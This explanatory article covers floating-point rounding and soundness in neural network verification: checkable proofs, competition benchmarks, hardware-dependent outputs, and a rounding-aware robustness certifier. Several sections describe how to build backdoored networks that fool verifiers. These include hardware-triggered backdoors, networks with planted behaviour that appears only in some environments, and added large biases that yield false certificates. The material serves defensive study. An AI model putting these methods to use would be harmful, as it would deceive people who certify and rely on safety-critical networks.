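A verifier can also search in ordinary floating point and produce a proof for a smaller program to check. Isac and colleagues added this feature to Marabou in 2022. The proof is a tree whose branches split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive. Each leaf contains a vector of weights showing that the constraints along the path to it contradict each other, by the argument with $c = 0$ above.

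The checker confirms that the branches cover all cases and recalculates the contradiction at each leaf. It can use exact fractions because it doesn't need to repeat the search, and each leaf requires only some multiplications and additions. If Marabou discarded a region because of a rounding error, the contradiction at that leaf will not hold when recalculated, and the checker will reject the proof.

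Exact mixed-integer solvers use a similar format called VIPR. According to Eifler and Gleixner's *Safe/Verifiable GMI cuts*, it contains the problem, the assumptions made in each branch, the weighted sums of constraints, the steps that round to whole numbers, and the steps that recombine the branches.

Checkable proofs are attractive for certification because an authority would have to trust only the checker, but each verifier has to be modified separately to produce them. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that existing proof production is tied to one verifier and can't be used to test most others.

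### Measured costs

PyRAT, the verifier from CEA List that came third in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, rounds its zonotopes soundly when it runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). On a graphics processor (GPU) it relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that doesn't let programs choose the rounding direction, so soundness is no longer guaranteed. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness without qualification in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, but add "on CPU" in the 2026 report. PyRAT competed on a CPU machine in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026.

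*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, proposed a verifier called JET that keeps outward rounding on a GPU. JET treats every neuron as an equation between variables, each of which has an interval. It adds the violation as a further constraint and narrows the intervals in both directions, from inputs to outputs and back. If an interval becomes empty, the region contains no violation. Otherwise JET runs the network on the region's midpoint, and if that is not a counterexample, it cuts the input region in half and continues. JET leaves regions narrower than $10^{-6}$ undecided, and then returns "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere.

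JET was compared with four other verifiers on nine queries from a benchmark whose correct answers are known. Each tool had five minutes per query and could not use the quick search for counterexamples that many tools run first.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU with sound rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
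| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was a false proof. The trade-off between soundness and speed is clearest in PyRAT, which, with sound rounding, ran out of time on the two queries that its GPU version got wrong. Tsao and Talbot attribute the timeouts to the time spent repeatedly switching the processor's rounding direction. JET made no mistakes, but it answered only the two smallest satisfiable queries and completed no proofs.

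Nine queries are too few to rank the tools. Disabling the search for counterexamples also removed a safeguard that normally hides such errors. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on the full benchmark in the 2025 competition. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to floating-point error but don't trace any to a particular operation, so some may have other causes.

Their separate test of Gurobi is weaker evidence. On a system of equations with sines and cosines, Gurobi's solution fell outside the interval that a sound solver guaranteed, but by at most about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is some 30 million times smaller than Gurobi's default tolerance. The test confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, as its documentation already states, but doesn't show that this error would change a verification result.

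### How wrong answers come to light

Few verifiers give a guarantee about their own arithmetic, so the field relies heavily on testing. The annual competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, which cancels fifteen correct ones. If every mistake were detected, guessing would raise a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 93.75% of the time.

A false "unsat" is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, then reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

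In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on the CPU of whichever machine the tool's developers had chosen. They allowed an output tolerance of $10^{-4}$, which would be about 0.04 points of score for ACAS Xu. A counterexample that counts only because of this tolerance can't overturn a proof, so a false proof isn't penalised if the only known violations are that close to the threshold. Rounding is also most likely to cause a false proof in these cases.

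In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of image-recognition networks. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The competition results could not expose the mistake because no participant found a counterexample to any of the properties.

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to catch such mistakes. They trained each network to misclassify a random point near an image but to classify correctly the nearby points that standard attacks find. They then discarded every query whose planted counterexample a stronger attack could find. Some queries have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that "sat" is always correct. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 queries with hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that reports any of those queries as proved must be wrong.

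The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. The 2026 competition included 60 of its queries on two networks. A bug here can be any programming error, and Zhou and colleagues don't present their findings as rounding errors. A planted counterexample that clearly violates the property is good for exposing a faulty formula, but a verifier whose bounds are wrong only in the seventh decimal place could pass every test.

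Developers can look for smaller errors inside their own tools. ACT, another 2026 entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether each neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier calculated. A value outside its bounds reveals a mistake even when the final answer is correct. But the sample values also contain rounding errors, so a discrepancy in the last few digits doesn't show which calculation was wrong.

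## Rounding and order of operations in the deployed network

Even if a verifier makes no rounding errors, its proof of property 1 for an ACAS Xu network applies to a function on the real numbers. The aircraft's computer evaluates a slightly different function because it rounds after nearly every operation. Its results depend on the execution environment, which consists of the processor, the software library, the number format and the order of the additions. The network file fixes the weights but leaves much of this environment open, so a single file can produce many slightly different functions.

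### A property that is true of the formula and false of the program

One activation function is enough to show the problem. SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases in real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives two float32 inputs for which the larger input has the smaller output:

| Step | $x = 15$ | $x = 15.00000286…$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1+\lvert x\rvert$, exact | 16 | 16.00000286… |
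| $1+\lvert x\rvert$ in float32 | 16 | 16.00000381… |
| Quotient in float32 | 0.9375 | 0.93749994… |

Float32 numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just above 15. The second sum lies exactly halfway between two float32 numbers just above 16, and the tie rounds up. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the quotient is one float32 step below 0.9375.

A verifier can correctly prove that the real-number SoftSign function never decreases, but the output of the float32 program can decrease as its input increases. The real-number function is also always less than 1, but the program returns exactly 1 at $x = 2^{24}$, because adding 1 to $x$ has no effect in float32 and the program therefore divides $x$ by itself.

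### Why the same weights give different outputs

The number format has the largest effect, and it isn't always the one the programmer chose. Tensor cores, the matrix units in NVIDIA's graphics processors, can run a nominally float32 multiplication in the TF32 format. TF32 stores only 10 significand bits of each input, the same as float16, so the error from rounding an input can be 8,192 times as large as in float32. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the PyTorch setting that turns TF32 off has no effect on routines generated by Triton, a common tool for writing GPU code.

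The order of additions depends on how the hardware divides the work. A 256-bit register can hold eight float32 partial sums, and a 512-bit register can hold sixteen. Several cores may each add up part of a sum. Some GPU routines combine the partial sums in whatever order they finish, so the result can change between runs on the same machine.

Many processors also have a fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third with only one rounding at the end. On the three-digit computer from the previous section, $1.17 \times 0.613 - 0.717$ gives 0 if the computer rounds the product to 0.717 before subtracting. A fused operation keeps the whole product, 0.71721, and returns 0.00021. A ReLU neuron with this sum is therefore active in the fused program and inactive in the unfused one. The fused result is more accurate, but a proof about the unfused program doesn't apply to the fused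 program.

For image networks, the choice of convolution algorithm matters too. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image. In one dimension, with inputs $d_0,\dots,d_3$ and weights $g_0, g_1, g_2$, two neighbouring outputs are

$$y_0 = d_0g_0 + d_1g_1 + d_2g_2, \qquad y_1 = d_1g_0 + d_2g_1 + d_3g_2.$$

This takes six multiplications. Winograd's method needs only four, if the program combines the weights in advance:

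$$m_1 = (d_0-d_2)\,g_0, \quad m_2 = (d_1+d_2)\,\tfrac{g_0+g_1+g_2}{2}, \quad m_3 = (d_2-d_1)\,\tfrac{g_0-g_1+g_2}{2}, \quad m_4 = (d_1-d_3)\,g_2,$$

$$y_0 = m_1+m_2+m_3, \qquad y_1 = m_2-m_3-m_4.$$

The two methods agree exactly in real arithmetic because the unwanted term $-d_2g_0$ in $m_1$ cancels. With rounding, smaller terms can be lost before it cancels. Take $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = g_2 = 0$, so $y_0$ should equal $d_0$, and let $d_0 = 0.00123$, $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 9.86$. The direct formula gives 0.00123 on the three-digit computer. Winograd's method first rounds $d_0 - d_2$ to −9.86, then adds 4.93 twice and gets 0.

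Programs often process several inputs together in a batch, and libraries use different routines for different batch sizes. The scores for one image can therefore also depend on how many other images are in the batch.

### How large the differences are

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used a matrix multiplication to sum the squared entries of a 100 × 100 matrix on two NVIDIA GPUs. Every entry was 0.01, so the exact sum is 1. The A100 returned 0.99999994, one float32 step below 1, and the H100 returned 0.99999905, sixteen steps below.

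In the widest survey of whole networks, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations with the same version of TensorFlow. They got up to 26 different output vectors for a single model and input. The 64 configurations without a GPU each gave the same output when a run was repeated, but together they produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model. On the 11 configurations with a GPU, 39 of 99 outputs were not repeatable.

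On ordinary processors, they traced the differences to register width and the number of cores. With two cores, nine processor types fell into five groups, each with identical outputs. With 16 cores, they fell into only three, probably because each core's share of the work had become too small to use the wide registers.

On GPUs, outputs differed mainly because of the choice of convolution algorithm. TensorFlow timed the available algorithms just before the first run and kept the fastest for each layer. It timed each algorithm only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the machine could change which one it chose. In 33 fresh sessions on one GPU, the same network used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

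Outputs still differed between processors at higher precision. For one classifier on a set of ordinary processors, Schlögl and colleagues counted three different outputs in float16, nine in float32 and four in float64. Float16 is so coarse that many different sums round to the same number. Weights converted to float64 have only zeros in the lower half of the significand, so fewer additions lose digits.

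Recent measurements show that the problem persists on newer hardware. Cooper and colleagues ran seven float32 matrix multiplications on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, using NVIDIA's own library. None of the seven gave identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, and the largest difference ranged from $2.7\times10^{-7}$ to $4.9\times10^{-6}$ of the output's scale. At a score of 1,500 on ACAS Xu, the top of that range would be about 0.007 points, although a whole network involves several multiplications in a row. Cooper and colleagues also wrote their own routines, which perform the same operations in the same order on every GPU. These gave identical results on all three GPUs and, for a given input, at every batch size tested, up to 64.

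Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small float32 image classifier on 1,000 images on a Raspberry Pi 5, changing only the library that performs the calculations. The outputs differed for every image, and on average only about 15 of the 23 stored significand bits agreed, but no predicted label changed. With the default library, four Raspberry Pi models with three different processor designs gave identical outputs. Converting the network to 8-bit integers made all the outputs match across libraries and devices.

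Their work also shows how easily an engineer can record the wrong environment. In an early experiment, the software accepted their request for one library without an error but ran its default library instead. They noticed only because they had logged which library each run used.

### False certificates near the decision boundary

Differences of this size can invalidate a proof that has almost no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in two ordinary trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Each had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and training had made both fairly robust. They used MIPVerify, the same verifier as in the attack by Zombori and colleagues.

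The smallest margin that the network reaches in the permitted region around an image changes gradually as the image changes. If this margin is positive for one image and negative for another, there are images between them for which it is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. MIPVerify can correctly report such an image as robust even though the rounding error of the running program is larger than the margin.

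Jia and Rinard found these images by changing the brightness of a normal image and repeatedly checking with MIPVerify whether the result was still robust. Close to the brightness where the answer changed, they used the verifier to find the permitted nearby image with the smallest margin. They then randomly changed its pixels by less than a millionth, staying inside the permitted region, until the running program misclassified it.

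They tried this with 32 images per network and five convolution routines available in PyTorch:

| Convolution routine | Digits, false certificates out of 32 | CIFAR-10, false certificates out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, NVIDIA's matrix-based routine | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

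Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, 32 of them with the Winograd routine. In 18 cases the program already misclassified the image the verifier supplied, so no random changes were needed.

Jia and Rinard searched for the worst images they could find, so the total does not estimate how often certificates fail in practice. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary, so a faster verifier might have exposed more false certificates.

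The verifier's own arithmetic may have caused some of the errors. MIPVerify relied on Gurobi, whose default tolerance of $10^{-6}$ is larger than the $10^{-7}$ to which Jia and Rinard narrowed their search, so some of the certificates could have been false even for the real-number network. The experiment shows that the combination of verifier and program was unsound, but it can't separate errors in the verifier's arithmetic from rounding in the program.

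CROWN, a less precise verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the images adjusted to lie near the boundary. Its bounds were too loose to prove robustness at such a small margin, which happened to protect it from false certifications. However, when Jia and Rinard were free to design the network, they built one that CROWN certified as robust but that misclassified a permitted input under all five routines.

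### Bounding the exact output and bounding every possible output

The verifier's task looks different once the environment is part of the problem. Let $M(z)$ be the exact margin at input $z$, and let $\hat M_h(z)$ be the margin that the program computes in environment $h$. A verifier that is sound for the real-number network finds a number $L$ with

$$L \le M(z) \quad\text{for every } z \in Z.$$

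To say anything about the deployed network, it needs

$$L \le \hat M_h(z) \quad\text{for every } z \in Z \text{ and every } h \in H,$$

where $H$ contains every environment in which the network might run. If the order of additions can change between runs, $H$ contains all the possible orders, even for a single machine. Szász and colleagues call the first kind of guarantee theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness. They prove that the methods used to achieve theoretical soundness, namely interval analysis and its variants, do not in general achieve practical soundness.

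Outward-rounded intervals cover the running program if the verifier performs the same operations as the program, in the same order and format. Suppose the program's values $a$ and $b$ lie inside the verifier's intervals. Their exact sum lies between the sum of the two lower bounds and the sum of the two upper bounds. The program rounds its sum, and the verifier rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up, so the program's result is still inside. The same argument works for products, and repeating it for each operation extends it to the whole network.

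The argument breaks down when the orders differ. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides, illustrates this with the sum of $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 in float64:

| Order | Program's result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53}+1)+1$ | $2^{53}$ | $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+4$ |
| $(1+1)+2^{53}$ | $2^{53}+2$ | $2^{53}+2$ only |

Float64 numbers just above $2^{53}$ are 2 apart. In the upper row, $2^{53}+1$ is halfway between two of them and rounds down to $2^{53}$, and the same happens when the program adds the other 1. Outward rounding allows for both errors, so the interval is wide. In the lower row, every step is exact, so the interval contains a single number.

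Now suppose the verifier uses the lower order and the program uses the upper one. The verifier proves that the sum is greater than $2^{53}$, which is true in real arithmetic, but the program returns exactly $2^{53}$. The verifier correctly rounded outward at every step, but its interval is for a different calculation from the one the program performs.

A difference in precision has the same effect. A float64 verifier calculates $2^{24}+1+1$ exactly in any order, while a float32 program that adds from left to right gets $2^{24}$. A more precise verifier makes the mismatch worse, because its interval becomes narrower while the program's rounding error stays the same size.

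Methods that carry formulas from layer to layer can also miss the program's result, even in a fixed environment. For example, if one layer adds 1 to its input and the next adds 1 again, a verifier working backwards from the output combines the two steps into $x+2$. For $x = 2^{53}$ it gets exactly $2^{53}+2$, but a float64 program that runs the layers in sequence returns $2^{53}$. To be sound for the program, the verifier has to add an allowance for the rounding in each layer before combining the layers.

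Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is also much harder to compute. The number of possible orders gives an idea of why. There are three ways to group a sum of three numbers, and for $n$ numbers there are

$$1 \times 3 \times 5 \times \cdots \times (2n-3).$$

That is about 34 million orders for ten numbers. A neuron in the second hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network adds 50 products and a bias, which allows about $2.7\times10^{78}$ orders. Libraries use very few of these, but which ones they use is often undocumented. A verifier can allow for the largest error that any order could cause instead of checking each one, but this gives looser bounds.

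To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks with a planted behaviour that appears in some environments but not in others, even though the weights are the same. Such a network can look safe in the environment the verifier assumes and misbehave in the one where it runs. The attacks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

A verifier with exact arithmetic would have caught the network that Zombori and colleagues built, but it cannot detect behaviour that appears only because of how a particular program rounds.

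In slides dated 11 February 2026, Szász announces two verifiers from the Szeged group, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that are designed to account for every order of additions. According to the slides, they are the only verifiers that can correctly bound the output of the planted networks. The slides describe the work as in preparation for publication, and no paper seems to have appeared yet.

### Whether ordinary networks are at risk

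There is good evidence that these rounding errors hardly matter in practice, because they are tiny and serious failures require an attacker. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found no label changes in 1,000 images, and Schlögl and colleagues found that labels rarely changed for natural inputs. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* notes that such deviations rarely affect predictions unless somebody exploits them. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that a numerical difference is harmless while the margin is large and shows only when it changes the leading class.

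For a network such as ACAS Xu, rounding probably doesn't change whether a property holds in most cases. If the highest clear-of-conflict score is 1,400, rounding errors of a few thousandths of a point can't push it past property 1's limit of 1,500. But an "unsat" answer doesn't rule out a true maximum of 1,499.999, which errors of that size could push over the limit.

The reply is weaker for systems that make many decisions in a row. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the text. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues that ran language models in 12 configurations, always choosing the highest-scoring token. The models used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 7 stored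 significand bits. Without any tampering, accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models gave diverging answers to almost every problem, usually within the first 100 tokens. Using float32 arithmetic reduced the share of diverging problems to under 3.4%.

In ACAS Xu, each advisory determines which of the 45 networks runs next, so two computers that round differently could give different advice for some time after a near-tie. This would often be harmless, because the network scores the two advisories about equally at the near-tie, but it would matter if a safety property forbade one of them.

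An attacker doesn't always need access to the network either. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, studied inputs that amplify small differences between the mathematical libraries of Intel, NVIDIA and Apple. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that hosts the group, explains that the same unmodified model could label one image a cat with Intel's library and a dog with NVIDIA's.

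An attacker with access to the network can do much more. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, the altered float32 image classifiers gave different labels on different GPUs for a chosen image in at least 94% of attempts, except on one pair of devices that computed identical results. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the change. A buyer who certifies a supplier's network on one machine and runs it on another can't rule out such a backdoor just because rounding errors are small.

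*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that rounding errors on GPUs are correlated with each other and follow patterns that depend on the batch size. It would therefore be a mistake to treat them as random noise that averages out, and an estimate that assumes independent errors could be too optimistic.

One precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example a score of at most 1,490 instead of 1,500, or robustness within 0.1 when the requirement is 0.09999. This should be enough for most ordinary networks, and it has little downside when the verifier can still find a proof. Jia and Rinard warn that the extra margin guarantees nothing if the engineer guesses its size. A network can contain large internal values that nearly cancel, as in the sum with $2^{53}$, or a late layer that multiplies everything by 10 million,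 and either can turn a tiny rounding error into a large change in the score. Murray has found further floating-point counterexamples to certificates based on real arithmetic, which the next section describes. A reliable margin has to be calculated from the network's own weights and cover every environment in which the network will run.

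## Verification methods that cover floating-point execution

Tobler and colleagues' certifier approves an input $x$ if every margin is greater than $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is again the limit on how quickly the margin can change and $\epsilon$ is a Euclidean distance. Murray adds to this test a reliable allowance for rounding in ReLU classifiers, calculated from their weights and the size of the input. Other researchers analyse the program's source code, replace floating-point numbers with integers, or define float32 arithmetic inside a proof assistant.

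### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

The false certificates that Jia and Rinard found came from a complete verifier, which can certify inputs with almost no margin. A test based on $L$ is more conservative, because $L$ has to hold for the whole input space and usually overestimates how far the margin can fall. Murray checked whether this was enough to offset rounding errors, using Tobler and colleagues' exact certifier and their three float32 networks, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

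The search started from a test image and used a standard attack to find a point just across the decision boundary. It then repeatedly halved the line between the two until it had a pair of points with different labels, one of which the certifier approved at a radius that included the other. Murray collected 30 such pairs for each network and rechecked them in exact arithmetic. Repeating the search with the networks running in other formats gave radii that follow the precision of the format:

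| Format of the running network | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| float16 | $4\times10^{-4}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$ |
| float32 | $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| float64 | $10^{-16}$ to $5\times10^{-15}$ |

The certifier is therefore unsound for the running network, but the float32 radii are at least 70,000 times smaller than the ones Tobler and colleagues used to evaluate the networks (0.141 to 0.3). Murray also searched at those standard radii, using only images with 8-bit pixels, and found no counterexample for any of the three networks. The search could have missed some, but most test images passed the certifier by a wide margin, and the rounding errors of these networks are tiny.

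The certifier never checks that rounding errors are tiny, which an attacker who controls the weights can exploit. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In float32, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so a hidden value of 0.7 becomes 1,000,000.6875. The output layer then multiplies and adds numbers of this size, and its rounding errors remain after the subtraction.

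The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. Since $L$ does not depend on the biases, the certifier did not detect the change and certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another 8-bit image within that radius to which the float32 network gave a different label. The same method with larger biases produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. These counts are lower bounds because the search was incomplete.

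Increasing $L$ would not solve the problem. The first section's example adds $2^{24}$ to a number and then subtracts it. In real arithmetic the output equals the input, so $L = 1$. In float32, an input of 1 gives 0, and the next number above 1 gives 2. These inputs differ by about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ and the outputs by 2, so $L$ would have to be almost 17 million. Murray instead keeps the $L$ of the real-number network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding.

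### Bounding the error layer by layer

The error law from the first section fails for subnormal results. Murray uses a version that covers them:

$$\mathrm{fl}(x\circ y) = (x\circ y)(1+\delta) + \eta, \qquad |\delta|\le u.$$

The extra term $\eta$ is zero for addition and subtraction. For multiplication and division, it is at most half the smallest subnormal number, so at most $2^{-150}$ in float32.

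A neuron with $n$ inputs adds up $n$ products. Each product goes through one multiplication and at most $n-1$ additions, so the computer rounds it at most $n$ times. Apart from the tiny $\eta$ terms, the error is therefore at most

$$\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1$$

times the sum of the products' absolute values. The order of the additions does not matter, because no order puts a product through more than $n-1$ of them.

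| Number of inputs | $\gamma_n$, float16 | $\gamma_n$, float32 | $\gamma_n$, float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (ACAS Xu hidden layer) | 0.025 | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ | $5.6\times10^{-15}$ |
| 784 (MNIST image) | 0.47 | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ | $8.7\times10^{-14}$ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10 image) | 3.5 | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ | $3.4\times10^{-13}$ |

For an MNIST image in float16, the guaranteed bound on rounding error is almost half the sum of the products' absolute values, which is far too loose to be useful.

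Errors from one layer also pass into the next. Let $D_\ell$ be an upper bound on the distance between the computed and exact outputs of layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ an upper bound on the length of the exact output vector. Write $\|W_\ell\|$ for the spectral norm of the weights and $|W_\ell|$ for the same matrix without its minus signs. For a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs, Murray's bound is

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell,$$

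$$\alpha_\ell = \|W_\ell\| + \gamma_{n+1}\,\||W_\ell|\|, \qquad \beta_\ell = \gamma_{n+1}\,\||W_\ell|\|\,r_{\ell-1} + u\,\|b_\ell\| + \text{(a tiny subnormal term)}.$$

The factor $\alpha_\ell$ bounds how much the layer can magnify errors it receives, and $\beta_\ell$ bounds the errors it adds. The subscript is $n+1$ because adding the bias requires one more rounding. The matrix of absolute values appears because two large products that nearly cancel still leave large rounding errors. ReLU is exact in floating point and never increases the difference between two numbers, so it does not increase the error bound.

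The calculation starts with $D_0 = 0$ and $r_0 = \|x\| + \epsilon$, and each layer gives $r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\,r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|$. For example, take the neuron $\max(0,\,2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$ from the first section, in float32, with $x = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Its weights have norm $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$, and $r_0 = 0.807$. With two inputs, $\gamma_3 \approx 1.8\times10^{-7}$, so

$$D_1 = 1.8\times10^{-7}\times 2.236\times 0.807 + 6.0\times10^{-8}\times 0.5 \approx 3.5\times10^{-7}.$$

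If the next layer multiplies this value by 1,000, it magnifies the old error to 0.00035 and adds at most 0.00027 of new error, so $D_2 \approx 0.00063$. The bound is conservative, partly because $r_1$ is 2.30 although the neuron's output cannot exceed 1.22 in this region.

None of this holds if a result overflows to infinity. Before calculating $D_\ell$, Murray therefore checks that no product or sum in layer $\ell$ can exceed the format's largest number. The computed vector entering the layer has length at most $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$. Multiplying this by the length of the longest row of $W_\ell$ gives a bound $S_\ell$ on the total size of the products, and multiplying it by the largest single weight gives a bound $M_\ell$ on any one product. Apart from another tiny subnormal term, the layer is safe if

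$$S_\ell(1+\gamma_n) + \max_i |b_{\ell,i}| < F_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad M_\ell < F_{\max},$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest finite number. The overflow check for each layer needs only the error bound from the layer before, so the argument is not circular.

### The final test

For the last layer, Murray bounds the error in the margin between two classes directly. Let $m$ be the exact margin and $\hat m$ the computed one. Let $E_{\text{ctr}}$ bound the difference between them at the original input $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ at every input $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$. Then

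$$\hat m(x') \;\ge\; m(x') - E_{\text{ball}} \;\ge\; m(x) - L\epsilon - E_{\text{ball}} \;\ge\; \hat m(x) - E_{\text{ctr}} - L\epsilon - E_{\text{ball}}.$$

The middle step uses $L$, which applies only to exact margins, so the argument has to move from the computed margin to the exact one and back. The certifier approves $x$ if, for every competing class,

$$\hat m(x) - L\epsilon - (E_{\text{ctr}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

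The running network therefore gives the same label to every representable input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The engineer can measure $\hat m(x)$ on one machine and deploy the network on another, provided that both machines follow the error law, because the two computed margins are linked only through exact margins.

Before deployment, the engineer can tighten the allowance by also running the network in float64. In Murray's hybrid mode, the certifier replaces the worst-case error at $x$ with the measured difference between the float32 and float64 values, plus float64's own small error bound. The certifier cannot measure the error at every neighbouring input, but it can use the float64 run to measure the size of the hidden values at $x$. Adding the furthest these can move when the input moves by at most $\epsilon$ gives smaller values of $r_\ell$ for the whole region, which Murray calls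 measured radii.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, using Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout. The certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines and has no formal proof of correctness.

### How many certificates survive

The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with altered biases. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certified and the network classified correctly. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

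| Network | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst-case bounds | Float32, hybrid | Float32, measured radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.28 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 78.94 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 25.57 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS, widest network | 62.69 | 59.13 | 59.98 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 74.97 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 69.74 | 70.06 |

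Covering rounding made little difference except on CIFAR-10. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, while $L\epsilon$ grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On CIFAR-10 the average rounding allowance was slightly larger than the average $L\epsilon$, so it more than doubled the margin that an image needed. Network size does not explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and lost about one percentage point.

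Width matters less. Murray trained HIGGS networks with 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, and the share of certified inputs lost to rounding rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With measured radii, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

The method is also fast, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Calculating the spectral norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions. In float64 the allowance removed no certificates, but in float16 the method certified no inputs.

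All six networks were trained with a method that keeps $L$ small. Networks trained without it may have much larger norms, which the error bound multiplies together, so these results probably do not carry over to ordinary networks.

### The comparison with GPUPoly

GPUPoly is the version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. Its developers say that it also covers floating-point execution, with separate settings for float64 and float32, and that both settings cover any order of additions. Murray assumes this claim is true. It needs its own proof because Szász and colleagues showed that interval methods do not, in general, cover other orders of addition.

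The float32 setting runs the analysis itself in float32, and the outward rounding accumulates until the bounds are too wide to prove much. To separate this effect from that of covering the network's own rounding errors, Murray modified GPUPoly to calculate in float64 while still allowing for float32 rounding in the network's multiplications. This version doesn't fully allow for rounding in the additions, so it is not sound for float32 and gives GPUPoly an advantage. The figures are again percentages of test images both certified and correctly classified.

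| Network | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, Murray's float32 version | GPUPoly's own float32 setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly outperforms Murray's certifier in real arithmetic but does much worse than it when both account for rounding. GPUPoly makes many small allowances for rounding error, which compound from layer to layer, whereas Murray's certifier subtracts a single allowance at the end.

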